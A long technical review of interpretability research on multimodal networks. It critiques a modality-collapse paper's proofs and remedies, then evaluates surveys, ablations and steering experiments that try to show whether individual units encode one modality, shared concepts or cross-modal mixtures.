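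Suppose such a model predicts patients' outcomes from clinical notes and laboratory values, and one fusion unit responds both to a useful phrase in the notes and to random variation in the laboratory values. Reducing the unit's influence removes the noise but also the response to the phrase. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that the noise cancels the benefit of the useful laboratory features, so the model stops using the laboratory values during training. They expect noise to mix with useful features more often than useful features mix with each other, provided the modalities carry complementary information.

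A network could avoid this sharing by changing the weights from the two modalities independently. They attribute the sharing to low-rank gradient updates, which change the weights along only a few independent directions. Sharing requires fewer directions than giving every feature its own, so they expect training to favour it.

They propose cross-modal distillation, which trains the neglected modality's encoder to imitate the output of a modality that the model does use. Noise in the laboratory values does not help the encoder imitate the notes, so the encoder discards the noise or moves it to separate dimensions, which the fusion network can ignore.

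The formal argument is weaker than this outline. The definition of interfering features requires two mutual information terms to sum to zero while at least one of the features is predictive. Mutual information is never negative, so both terms must be zero and neither feature can be predictive. Under the low-rank theorem, weights carrying γ features per dimension lie within γ^(−1/t) of the matrix that training approaches, where t is the number of training steps. For γ = 4, this bound is 0.25 after one step and 0.99 after 100. It loosens as training continues and soon hardly depends on γ, so it does not show that training favours sharing.

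### Does mixing grow quadratically?

Lemma 1 of the paper concerns the probability p that a unit carries features from different modalities. With m modalities, it states that

p ≥ m(m − 1)(dim f_min)² / (Σ dim f_i)²,

where dim f_i is the size of encoder i's output and f_min is the encoder with the smallest output. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that mixing grows quadratically with m.

The bound's numerator and denominator both grow quadratically with the number of modalities, m. If every encoder has d outputs, the bound is m(m − 1)d²/(md)² = (m − 1)/m, which is 1/2 for two modalities, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four, and approaches 1 as m increases. Quadratic growth from 1/2 would give 3/2 for three modalities, which is impossible for a probability.

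Adding an encoder can even lower the bound when the encoders have different numbers of outputs. The bound is 0.5 for two encoders with 100 outputs each, and adding a third with 10 outputs lowers it to 0.014. The actual share of feature pairs that cross modalities rises slightly, from 50 to 55 per cent, so the bound is not very informative in this case.

The proof treats each encoder output as one feature, assumes that a shared unit holds two features, and counts every pair as equally likely. The result is the chance that two features drawn at random come from different modalities. It applies only to units that already share features, so it cannot be used to predict how many units in a network are shared or how many mix modalities. The assumption of random pairing also conflicts with the toy model, in which correlations influence which features overlap.

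### Explicit Basis Reallocation

Chaudhuri and colleagues also propose a more direct remedy, Explicit Basis Reallocation (EBR), which changes the encoders and leaves the fusion network's design alone. It works as follows:

1. After each modality's encoder, a small network maps the output to an intermediate code, and a second small network maps that code back to the original size.
2. A discriminator learns to identify the modality from the intermediate code.
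3. The encoder and the first small network learn to make the discriminator fail, while also reducing the error of the final prediction.
4. The second small network learns only to reduce the prediction error, and passes its output to the fusion network.

Training switches between the discriminator's loss and the prediction loss every ten epochs. If a modality is missing at test time, the system passes the intermediate code of the most similar available modality through the missing modality's second network.

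The third step makes codes from different modalities hard to tell apart. That could encourage units that encode concepts shared across modalities as easily as units devoted to one modality, so an improvement from EBR does not show that the fusion units became less mixed.

### What the experiments measured

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested both remedies on MIMIC-IV, which has hospital records from about 180,000 patients, and on avMNIST, which has 1,500 samples of written and spoken digits. On MIMIC-IV, the models predicted death within 90 days of discharge and readmission within 15 days. The scores below for these tasks are AUC-ROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The first three rows use MUSE, an existing fusion method.

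| Measure | No remedy | Distillation | EBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, death | 0.920 | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| avMNIST accuracy, 95% of audio missing | 94.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Redundancy (VIF), two modalities | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Redundancy (VIF), five modalities | 4.70 | 2.68 | 1.55 |
| Modality classifier's cross-entropy | 5.66 | 2.09 | 0.59 |

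With MIMIC-IV modalities hidden at random, EBR's substitution method achieved an average score of 0.853 for predicting death, against 0.824 for MUSE. The remedies improve prediction, but these results do not show what individual units encode.

Another test compared the neglected modality's encoder, trained only through the fusion network, with a copy that also trained directly on the labels. In a version with contrastive training, the first encoder's lowest loss rose from 27.7 with two modalities to 167.3 with five, while the copy's stayed between 5.3 and 9.6. The copy had an advantage because it trained on the loss being measured. Still, the widening gap suggests a neglected encoder learns less as modalities are added, which could happen with or without mixed units.

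The rank results are also only indirect evidence about mixing in single units. Rank is the number of independent directions that a representation uses. As Chaudhuri and colleagues gave the neglected modality more weight in training, the rank of one generative model fell from 477 to 96. With EBR, it fell only from 485 to 395. But a layer that encodes only images, with no cross-modal mixtures, could also have a low rank. Chaudhuri and colleagues also measured how similar the fused representation was to each modality's own. This similarity indicates whether the fused representation retains information from a modality, but not whether the same units encode both.

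The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how well the other units predict a given unit, but it can fail to detect mixing. In the rotated code described earlier, both units mix sound and picture. If the sound and picture values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the units are also uncorrelated, so each unit's VIF is 1, the lowest possible value.

The modality classifier comes closest to measuring mixing. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained it to identify a single-modality model's input from the model's weights, then applied it to the weights of a fusion network with two modalities. They interpret high cross-entropy as uncertainty about which modality a unit serves, but a classifier that gave each modality a probability of one half would score ln 2, or 0.69. Scores of 5.66 and 2.09 mean the classifier often gave high probability to the wrong modality, by whatever labels they used, and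 EBR's 0.59 is only slightly better than an even guess. They also never trained the classifier on fusion weights, so its errors may reflect unfamiliar inputs.

A more direct test would change one input at a time and record each unit's response. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, had already introduced such a measure. For unit i, let V_A be the variance of its activity when input A changes and B stays fixed, and V_B the variance when B changes and A stays fixed. Its relative source variance is

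(V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B),

which is 1 if the unit depends only on A, −1 if it depends only on B, and 0 if it is equally sensitive to both. A score of 0 does not distinguish a shared concept from an unrelated mixture, but it does establish that the unit responds to both inputs.

### Other explanations of collapse

Differences in learning speed can produce collapse without any shared noise. In a linear network with one hidden layer, as Kleinman and colleagues explain, a pattern with strength s in the relation between inputs and targets grows as

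a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is its initial strength in the network and τ sets the time scale. Starting from a₀ = 0.001, a pattern with s = 3 reaches half its final strength at about 1.3τ, and one with s = 1 at about 3.5τ. If the stronger pattern comes from text and the weaker from images, the network relies on text first. A linear network eventually learns both, but a nonlinear one may keep the early solution.

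Unequal gradients are a related explanation. All the encoders learn from one shared loss, and *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) argues that the modality most closely aligned with the loss gradient receives most of the useful updates. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) describes adjusting gradient sizes as the main remedy, while *MILES* (2025) lowers only the dominant modality's learning rate. Other causes proposed in *MOSAIC* (2026) and *MiMIC* (2026) include different rates of overfitting, biased datasets and conflicting gradients. These explanations can overlap, and Chaudhuri and colleagues mention conflicting gradients in their own proof as a possible reason why training stops improving.

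Joint training can also weaken the dominant modality's pathway. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) tested seven configurations and found that a common form of fusion reduced that pathway's accuracy by an average of 11.6 percentage points compared with training the modality alone. Part of the drop may come from the shared classifier, which was not optimised for input from only one pathway.

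Kleinman and colleagues produced a similar failure with two equally informative inputs, the left and right halves of small photographs. They blurred the right half early in training, then trained for 180 more epochs with both halves sharp. If the blur had lasted long enough, the final-layer units responded almost entirely to the left half. In another experiment, the halves initially came from different photographs, and some units later responded to the left half and others to the right. Both inputs were visual, so this is not direct evidence about sound and pictures, but it shows that a network can make little use of an input while its final units are specialised instead of mixed.

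If shared noise causes collapse, a collapsing fusion layer should contain many units that respond to useful features of one modality and noise from another, and widening the layer may help. If collapse occurs because one modality learns more slowly, the units may respond mainly to the dominant modality even in a wide layer. The success of distillation does not show which explanation is right, because distillation also trains the weaker encoder before fusion begins, which gives a slow modality a head start.

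## Surveys of which inputs activate each unit

Kleinman and colleagues' measure requires inputs that an experimenter can vary one at a time. Researchers who survey large models usually use an easier method. They run the model on thousands of inputs, record every unit's activation, find the inputs that activate each unit most strongly, and label the unit with what those inputs have in common. The label may be a concept, such as "dog", or just a modality.

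### Formats and channels in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to CLIP's image encoder. OpenAI's account of the study describes collecting the dataset images that activate a unit most and adjusting an image step by step to maximize the unit's activation. One unit responded to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. A finance unit responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$". Goh and colleagues found most of the encoder's units easy to interpret.

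They called these units multimodal, but photographs, drawings and pictures of words all enter the encoder as pixels. The units therefore respond to one concept in several visual formats, not in several modalities. Because the encoder recognizes written words, a handwritten label can cause it to misclassify an image.

In a general-purpose audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found units that responded to the speaker's gender in two different collections of speech. These shared units were much more common when the model had trained without labels than with them.

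The lack of a unit for a concept is poor evidence that a network does not represent it. CLIP, for example, could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but Goh and colleagues found no "San Francisco" unit. The concept also did not seem to break down neatly into units for things like "California" and "city". They concluded that the model probably stores it along a direction in activation space or in some more complicated form.

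### Counting units in LLaVA 1.5

In a backbone, images and text do arrive through separate channels. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, surveyed all 352,256 feed-forward units of LLaVA 1.5, a language model that receives its images from a CLIP encoder. They ran 23,000 image–text pairs through the model and kept the 50 that activated each unit most strongly. From the unit's activity on the image and text tokens of those samples, they estimated the probability that it was visual, text, multimodal or "unknown". They then repeated the survey on a second model, InternVL 2.5. With a cut-off of 80 per cent, the results were:

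| | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | 352,256 | 458,752 |
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No class reaches 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% |
| Explanation scores | 0.160 to 0.240 | 0.148 to 0.194 |

The largest group in both models is the units that the survey leaves unclassified. A unit that looks visual in some of its top samples and multimodal in others may not reach 80 per cent for either class, so 5.5 per cent is not an estimate of how many of LLaVA's units respond to both modalities. The balance between visual and text units also reverses between the two models, and it is hard to say why because the models differ in many ways.

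"Multimodal" here means active on both kinds of token, so the class includes shared-concept units and cross-modal mixtures. The other classes can also contain mixtures, since one unit Xu and colleagues describe responds to both donuts and carrots.

Xu and colleagues tested the labels with explanation scores. GPT-4o wrote explanations of units from the samples that activated them most strongly, and the researchers compared the activations predicted from these explanations with the real ones. Scores around 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, mean that the predictions were poor, either because the units have no simple meaning or because 50 samples out of 23,000 give a misleading picture of them.

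Xu and colleagues plotted the layer distribution of the 10,000 most clear-cut units of each class in InternVL 2.5. Visual and text units were common in the early and middle layers and rare in the late layers, where multimodal units were more common. Xu and colleagues suggest that the early layers process each modality and the late ones reason over both.

### How the rule sets the proportions

Xu and colleagues used different thresholds for image and text tokens. This is reasonable because LLaVA 1.5 turns a picture into 576 tokens, whereas a short caption may have 30. A unit that ignores modality and crosses some threshold on a random 1 per cent of tokens would do so at least once in 99.7 per cent of pictures but in only 26 per cent of captions. If one active token were enough to count as a response, this unit would usually look visual. Separate thresholds can correct for such differences,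 but changing either one also changes how some units are classified.

A newer survey by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *NeuPAT*, gives very different proportions. They looked for the units that each kind of input relies on so that they could add vision to language models without damaging their language skills. They scored each unit separately on text-only and visual samples, multiplying its typical activation by the size of its output weights. For each modality, they then took the smallest set of units in each layer that made up 80 per cent of the total score. In a Qwen3-4B backbone, about 45 per cent of units were in both sets, 20 per cent in the language set only, 20 per cent in the vision set only and 15 per cent in neither.

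The 45 per cent overlap is close to what chance would produce. Each set contains about 65 per cent of the units, so two random sets of that size would have 0.65 × 0.65, or 42 per cent, of the units in common. They would leave 23 per cent in each single-modality group and 12 per cent in neither, which is also close to what the survey found. A stricter coverage rule would lower the overlap expected by chance. If each set held 30 per cent of the units and the sets were unrelated, only 9 per cent of units would count as shared.

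Another problem is that Jin and colleagues' visual score averages over every non-padding token in a visual sample, including any text that accompanies the image. A unit that responds only to words could therefore get a high score for both modalities.

Other surveys fix the proportion of modality-specific units in advance. *MINER* (2024) selects 2 per cent of units by default in Qwen2-VL, which processes images, and Qwen2-Audio, which processes sound, so this figure is not an estimate of how common such units are. No image-only or audio-only datasets existed for these tasks, so the study used fixed text prompts to limit the text's influence.

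### Units for kinds of picture

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, used a similar approach to look for units specific to one of five domains: everyday scenes, medicine, documents, driving and remote sensing. For each unit, they measured the activation rate in each domain (the share of tokens on which the unit was active), rescaled the five rates to add up to 1, and computed their entropy. Low entropy means most of the activity comes from one or two domains. They selected the 1 per cent of units with the lowest entropy and called each one specific to every domain in which its activation rate passed a threshold.

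A unit might be active on 8 per cent of remote-sensing tokens and 1 per cent of the tokens in each of the other four domains. Rescaled to sum to 1, these rates become 0.67 for remote sensing and 0.08 for each other domain, which gives an entropy of 1.10 out of a maximum of 1.61. A unit with rates of 80 and 10 per cent has the same entropy, although it is ten times as active in every domain. The threshold on the activation rate is there because entropy does not capture this difference.

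In the backbone of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA 1.5, Huo and colleagues counted 2,120 units for remote sensing, 1,536 for driving, 915 for medicine, 683 for everyday scenes and 423 for documents. The counts total 5,677, but 1 per cent of the backbone is only about 3,500 units, so many of the "specific" units must belong to more than one domain.

A domain-specific unit may also respond to text, because every sample paired a picture with a question and the activation rates include both. A driving unit could respond to roads or to the way people phrase questions about driving. Huo and colleagues suspect that the many driving units in another model, InstructBLIP, reflect difficulty with the questions rather than the pictures. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts similar methods to questions about different countries and languages, where pictures and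 wording are again likely to vary together.

### What the strongest inputs leave out

Suppose a unit responds strongly to 60 dog photos in a dataset and half as strongly to every doorbell sound. Its top 50 samples are all dog photos, so a survey of those samples would label it visual and miss its response to doorbells. If the dataset had contained only 20 dog photos, doorbell sounds would have filled the other 30 places and the unit would have appeared to encode a mixture.

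Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that labels can depend on the dataset in this way. The questions from the website Quora that most activated unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events or began with dates, and those from novels suggested a third pattern. When two people looked for patterns in each unit's top ten sentences, both found one for 80 per cent of units, compared with 14 per cent for random sets of sentences. However, the patterns changed between datasets, and each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

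Random directions showed patterns in 82 per cent of cases, just as often as units did. That result may not apply to feed-forward units, because Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of the token vector, where no activation function singles out the axes. Dependence on the dataset is a problem for both the coordinates and feed-forward units.

In surveys of multimodal models, the proportion of inputs from each modality matters as much as their content. If a survey uses many photographs and few sounds, the inputs that activate a unit most strongly will be mostly photographs, even if the unit responds equally well to both.

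A unit's weaker responses can also represent something different from its strong ones. Goh and colleagues noticed that what some CLIP units represent changes abruptly between medium and strong activation, and that negative values before the ReLU often have a separate meaning. Many newer backbones have gated units whose outputs can be negative, and ranking inputs by highest activation ignores those negative outputs.

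Surveys that label units also need a way to score the labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If we check only the inputs that activate the unit, "pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", which is too broad. If we check only whether the unit responds to inputs that fit the label, "dog" gets a perfect score, although it is too narrow. Intersection over union avoids both errors by dividing the number of inputs that fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do either. On the six pictures in the example, it gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

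Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores of how well a label describes a unit. They randomly removed correct labels or added wrong ones, which should make the score fall. Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve. Judging a label only on the inputs that activate the unit most strongly failed the test.

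Another check is to generate new inputs from the label. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses an image generator to produce pictures of the labelled concept and measures how strongly they activate the unit. The label with the strongest average response scores 1 and the one with the weakest scores 0, so even a unit that barely responds to anything has a label with a perfect score. Generating barking sounds as well as dog photos would extend the test to concepts shared across modalities.

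### Image information on text tokens

Because attention copies information between tokens, even a complete record of a unit's activity would not show where the information came from.

Huo and colleagues decoded the intermediate vectors of InstructBLIP into predictions of the next word, using a technique called the logit lens. For a question about a satellite image, the vector at the last text token decoded to "no", the correct answer. The words of the question do not contain that answer, so a unit active at that token may be responding to the image. *OmniDrop* (2026) also observed text tokens drawing on other modalities, in Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes in text, images, video and sound. When the model answered questions about a video, its text tokens attended most to the stretches of sound and picture that contained the answer.

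The error is mostly that responses to visual information are counted as responses to text. In LLaVA-style models, the image comes before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so image tokens contain nothing from the question, but text tokens can contain a good deal from the image. Some of the 14.2 per cent of LLaVA units that Xu and colleagues class as text may therefore respond to visual information. The rise in multimodal units towards the end of InternVL 2.5 may also be partly due to image information being copied into text tokens. To check, one could keep the text fixed, change the image, and record whether a unit's activity on the text tokens changes.

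### The same concept in separate runs

Two surveys from 2026 avoid much of this problem by presenting each modality in its own run and comparing the resulting lists of units. They compare concepts as well as modalities.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, studied Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. In one run, the model received a recording of an angry voice and a question about it, and they measured activity only on the audio tokens. In the other, it received a sentence such as "The speaker feels angry," and they measured activity only on that sentence. For each label, they ranked units by their average activation for that label minus their average for the other labels. A unit that averages 9.0 for angry voices and 8.9 for the rest scores only 0.1, while one that averages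 2.0 and 0.5 scores 1.5, so units that are about equally active for every label rank low.

Lin and colleagues found that the top 100 or 200 units for a sound overlapped with those for its description far more than expected by chance. Qwen2.5-Omni has about half a million feed-forward units, so two random sets of 200 would share fewer than 0.1 units on average. The overlap was also larger when the labels matched ("dog" with "dog") than when they did not ("dog" with "cat"), in all nine combinations of model and task where this could be tested. This is good evidence for shared-concept units, at least for animal sounds, emotions and spoken languages. When they compared whole activation vectors instead, matching labels explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in similarity, because activity unrelated to the label dominated the vectors.

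Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, compared the units that respond to emotion in voices with those that respond to emotion in faces in Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni. They assigned each unit to the emotion for which it fired most often, scored it by how much more often it fired for that emotion than for the next one, and took the top 0.5 per cent for each emotion. A unit that fires on 30 per cent of tokens for anger and 22 per cent for fear scores 8 points and may count as an anger unit, though it also responds to fear. The units selected for voices and for faces overlapped only a little, but the overlap tended to be larger when the emotion was the same.

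The overlap could reflect a shared stage of choosing an answer instead of shared perception, since both tasks offered the same five emotions. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the options and had the models reply with a letter, which rules out units that track a particular letter but not units that represent "the answer is anger."

The surveys' results are more consistent about depth than about proportions. Lin and colleagues also found that shared units concentrate in later layers, and Zhao and colleagues found emotion units for both voices and faces mainly in the middle and later layers. Copying between audio and text tokens cannot explain Lin and colleagues' result, because they presented the sentences in runs without audio.

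Neither survey estimates how many units of each kind a model has, because both either fix the length of their lists of units or choose it to maximise overlap. They also test only certain labels, so a unit that responds to both angry voices and angry sentences might also respond to doorbells.

### Selective units and useful units

A unit can respond selectively to one kind of input without contributing much to the output. When Huo and colleagues switched off LLaVA-NeXT's remote-sensing units, the last layer's hidden state changed by 50 per cent of its length, compared with 33 per cent when they switched off the same number of random units. Yet accuracy on remote-sensing questions fell only from 42.5 to 38.5 per cent. Switching off the driving units raised the score on driving questions from 20.6 to 24.2.

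Conversely, Lin and colleagues found that their shared units mattered about as much for recognising sounds as the most audio-specific units, although 37 to 74 per cent of the shared units were less audio-specific than every unit in that comparison group. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) ranks units by contribution from the start. It prompts a model for the same piece of knowledge with text, an image and both, scores each unit's contribution in each case, and compares the top 50, 100 or 1,000 units.

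## Experiments that switch units off or push them

A unit's response may not affect the model's answer because later layers do not use its output, another unit cancels it, or several other units carry the same information. Recordings of activity cannot rule these cases out, so researchers either switch units off (ablation) or steer them. Steering means pushing the units' activity up or along a chosen direction to see whether the output changes as predicted.

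Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared units that respond to an input with units that affect the model's performance. They ranked the units of two vision-language models in several ways, switched off the top 1 per cent of each ranking, and averaged the relative loss of performance over four tasks: answering questions about pictures, reading text in them, captioning them and matching them to captions. Their own method scores a unit by how far its output pushes the model towards the correct answer, and by how much of that push disappears when they disrupt the attention heads most important to the task.

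| Ranking used to pick the top 1% | Loss in LLaVA 1.5 | Loss in Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Share of tokens on which the unit fires | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Entropy of firing rates | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Contribution to the answer | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Random choice | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Units with high activity matter more than random ones, but only about half as much as units picked for their contribution. The entropy ranking, which Huo and colleagues used to find units specialized for particular kinds of picture, did little better than chance in LLaVA 1.5 and worse than chance in Qwen2.5-VL.

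For directions, the gap between share of variance and effect on the model can be even wider. According to *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026), five directions unrelated to text account for 97.6 per cent of the variance in the vectors that Qwen2-Audio's adapter passes to the backbone. Removing them improved the model's loss by 0.1 per cent, whereas removing five text-aligned directions, which account for only 1.8 per cent of the variance, worsened it by 1.0 per cent.

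### What a convincing test needs

The three kinds of unit predict different patterns of damage. Suppose the model depends on a unit that responds to dog photos, and we switch it off:

| What the unit encodes | Dog photos | Barks | Doorbells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs in images only | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Dogs in both modalities | Worse | Worse | Unchanged |
| Dog photos and doorbell sounds | Worse | Unchanged | Worse |

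An experiment that tests only dog photos gives the same result in all three cases. Most experiments also ablate hundreds or thousands of units at once, so a set of image units and sound units could produce the second pattern without any shared-concept units.

Switching off enough units of any kind does some damage, so a test needs a random set of the same size for comparison. The random units should come from the same layers and, ideally, be about equally active, because silencing a more active unit removes more of the signal than silencing a less active one, whatever they encode.

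An ablation experiment also needs to test unrelated tasks, because some units are necessary for almost everything. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that masking a small number of critical feed-forward units in a vision-language model's backbone destroyed both its language and its descriptions of images. Someone who tested only the descriptions might have mistaken these for vision units. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports that switching off the units shared by a language model and a vision-language model reduced every score to 0.0, while switching off equal numbers of random units caused a moderate drop. The shared units are clearly important, but failure on every task reveals little about what they encode.

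In emotion recognition, the extra control is to check whether switching off units selected for one emotion also lowers accuracy on the others. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) selected units for each emotion in several ways. In Qwen2.5-Omni, on one collection of speech, switching off the units that fired most often for an emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by 9.00 points and on the other emotions by 8.97. Switching off units that fired much more often for one emotion than for any other lowered accuracy on that emotion by 13.5 points and raised it on the others by 1.4. Both sets pass a test against random units, but only the second is specific to an emotion.

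The effect of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the unit's activity. If a unit always stays between 2.9 and 3.1, it carries almost no information about the input, but setting it to zero shifts the next layer's input further than any real example would. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of audio models that receive contradictory sound and text, therefore replaced activations with their average. It also ablated text components only at text tokens and audio components only at audio tokens. Without that restriction, an ablation removes a unit's activity at both text and audio tokens.

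Even a selective loss can mislead if one task is more fragile than another. If removing "image units" harms captioning but not grammar, captioning may be harder and might have failed first whichever units were removed. A double dissociation addresses this problem by also requiring a second set of units whose removal harms the text task but spares the image task.

### Image features become words in GPT-J

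*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) reports an early ablation of this kind in GPT-J, a 28-layer language model trained only on text. GPT-J was joined to an image encoder trained without any text, and only the single linear layer between them was trained to connect the two. This layer turned each image into 196 vectors that GPT-J could process like words, so the combined model could write captions.

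The vectors entering GPT-J did not yet resemble words. Their nearest vocabulary entries matched the picture no better than the nearest entries to random vectors did, so the translation had to happen inside the transformer. To find the units involved, Schwettmann and colleagues gave each one an attribution score for the first noun of the caption:

g = Z · ∂y/∂Z,

where Z is the unit's value at an image patch, before the activation function, and y is the model's score for the noun. If Z is 2 and the noun's score rises by 0.3 for each increase of 1 in Z, then g is 0.6. This is a rough estimate of how much the noun's score would fall if Z were zero.

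They then converted the output weights of the highest-scoring units into the words those weights make more likely. For a unit in layer 14 that responded to horses, these words included "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". For about half of the top units, the words were mostly recognisable English. Most of the top units were between layers 5 and 10.

Switching off the 6,400 top-scoring units, about 1.4 per cent of GPT-J's feed-forward units, lowered the noun's probability by 80 per cent on average. Switching off the same number of random units from the same layers hardly changed it. As more top-scoring units were switched off, the caption "a dog with a cat" became "a tiger", and "a man and his horse" became "the soldiers". Neither caption changed when 6,400 random units were switched off.

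Schwettmann and colleagues chose the units for their effect on a noun and then measured how ablating them changed that noun's probability, so some drop was to be expected. They tested only captioning, so the same ablation might also have stopped GPT-J from writing about horses in response to text.

GPT-J was trained only on text and its weights stayed fixed, so these units cannot have developed to process images. The linear layer must have learned to activate units that already had some use in processing text. This makes it plausible that the units encode concepts shared between images and text. Their output weights are weak evidence of that, though, because a unit that promotes the word "horses" might fire on the phrase "a herd of wild" and not on "horse".

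### MINER and the missing 2 per cent

*MINER*, whose fixed quota of units came up in the discussion of surveys, set out to find units specific to each modality in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio. It works in four steps:

1. Sort the tokens into text, image, video, audio and "special" tokens, which are markers that the model adds to its input.
2. Score each unit on each type of token with five measures: how often it is positive, its average activation, its maximum, and two averages weighted by attention.
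3. Combine the measures and add up the results over many samples, which gives each unit one score per modality.
4. Select the highest scores, with or without fixed quotas for each layer and modality.

The first step assumes that most information stays within tokens of its own type. The study supports this assumption by showing that tokens attend far more to their own type than to others, but the answer may depend on a small amount of information copied between types.

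Switching off 2 per cent of units cut the average score from 0.56 to 0.24 in Qwen2-VL and from 0.69 to 0.31 in Qwen2-Audio. These are the results of the most damaging selection for each model, and the averages combine several measures, including the following:

| Model | Task | Intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Reading text in images | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2-VL | Similarity of captions to human ones | 0.79 | 0.15 |
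| Qwen2-VL | Questions about videos | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2-VL | Text-only exam questions | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Transcribing speech | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Classifying coughs, laughs and similar sounds | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Text-only exam questions | 0.40 | 0.00 |

These ablations removed the selected units for all modalities together, so they could not show whether each set harmed only its own modality. The results for Qwen2-Audio suggest that the harm extends to other modalities. Its most damaging selection came from text-only exam questions, yet removing those units nearly halved the transcription score. Removing units selected using only recorded speech and its fixed instructions lowered the transcription score from 0.94 to 0.85 and the exam score from 0.40 to 0.01.

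The exam questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, a sign of general breakdown. *MINER* removed text, image and special units separately in one experiment, but measured the effect only on captioning. Captioning got worse as units for more modalities were removed, which does not show that removing image units leaves text tasks unaffected.

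Removing a random 2 per cent of units barely changed the score, which was 0.90 before and 0.89 or 0.90 after. Several of *MINER*'s own selections had little more effect. The score after ablation ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, depending on the measures and quotas used to select units, and weighting all five measures equally gave 0.86 to 0.90. Removing 1 per cent of units had a minimal effect, while removing 5 per cent nearly destroyed performance. The study is good evidence that a few units matter far more than most, but weak evidence that those units belong to particular modalities.

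### The same concept in sound and in words

Lin and colleagues selected units by concept instead of by modality. They defined a unit's distinctiveness for a label as its average activation for that label minus its average for the other labels, and ranked units by this score once for recordings and once for sentences. They call the units in the top k of both rankings cross-modal concept neurons.

The subtraction explains why this method finds matches that cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two whole activation vectors, mostly misses. In a simplified example with three units, one is always at 100, one responds to dogs and one responds to cats. A bark and a sentence about a dog both give (100, 2, 0), while a sentence about a cat gives (100, 0, 2). The bark's cosine similarity is 1 with the dog sentence and 0.9996 with the cat sentence, because the first unit dominates both comparisons.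 Subtracting the cat sentence's activations from the bark's removes the 100 and leaves 2 for the dog unit and −2 for the cat unit. In the real models, whether the labels matched explained between 9 and 92 per cent of the variation in unit overlap, and it explained less of the variation in cosine similarity in every combination of model and task.

Lin and colleagues report overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 share x units, the index is x/(200 − x). For emotions in DeSTA2.5-Audio the index is 0.12, which means the lists share about 21 units. So roughly 79 of the 100 most distinctive units for an emotion in sound are not among the top 100 for the same emotion in text. Across all the model and task combinations that used lists of 100, the index ran from 0.094 to 0.264, or about 17 to 42 shared units.

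Some of those shared units are not specific to the concept. For mismatched emotions in DeSTA2.5-Audio, such as an angry voice and a sentence about sadness, the index averaged 0.074, or about 14 shared units. Pairs with matching emotions shared only about eight more. The difference was much larger for animal sounds in Audio Flamingo 3, where matched pairs shared about 42 units and mismatched pairs about 18.

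#### Pushing the shared units

Lin and colleagues tried to steer a model towards "happy" while it processed inputs such as an angry voice. For each shared unit, they took the average activation for written sentences about happiness, subtracted the average for written sentences about anger, and added a multiple of the difference to the unit's activity. They counted how often the model then chose "happy" and compared the result with that for five random sets of the same number of units.

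The shared units beat the random sets by a statistically significant margin for 35 of 48 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, but for 7 of 24 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. In the most striking case, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled every silent recording as having a happy speaker when the shared units were steered, compared with 20 per cent without steering and 45 per cent with the best random set.

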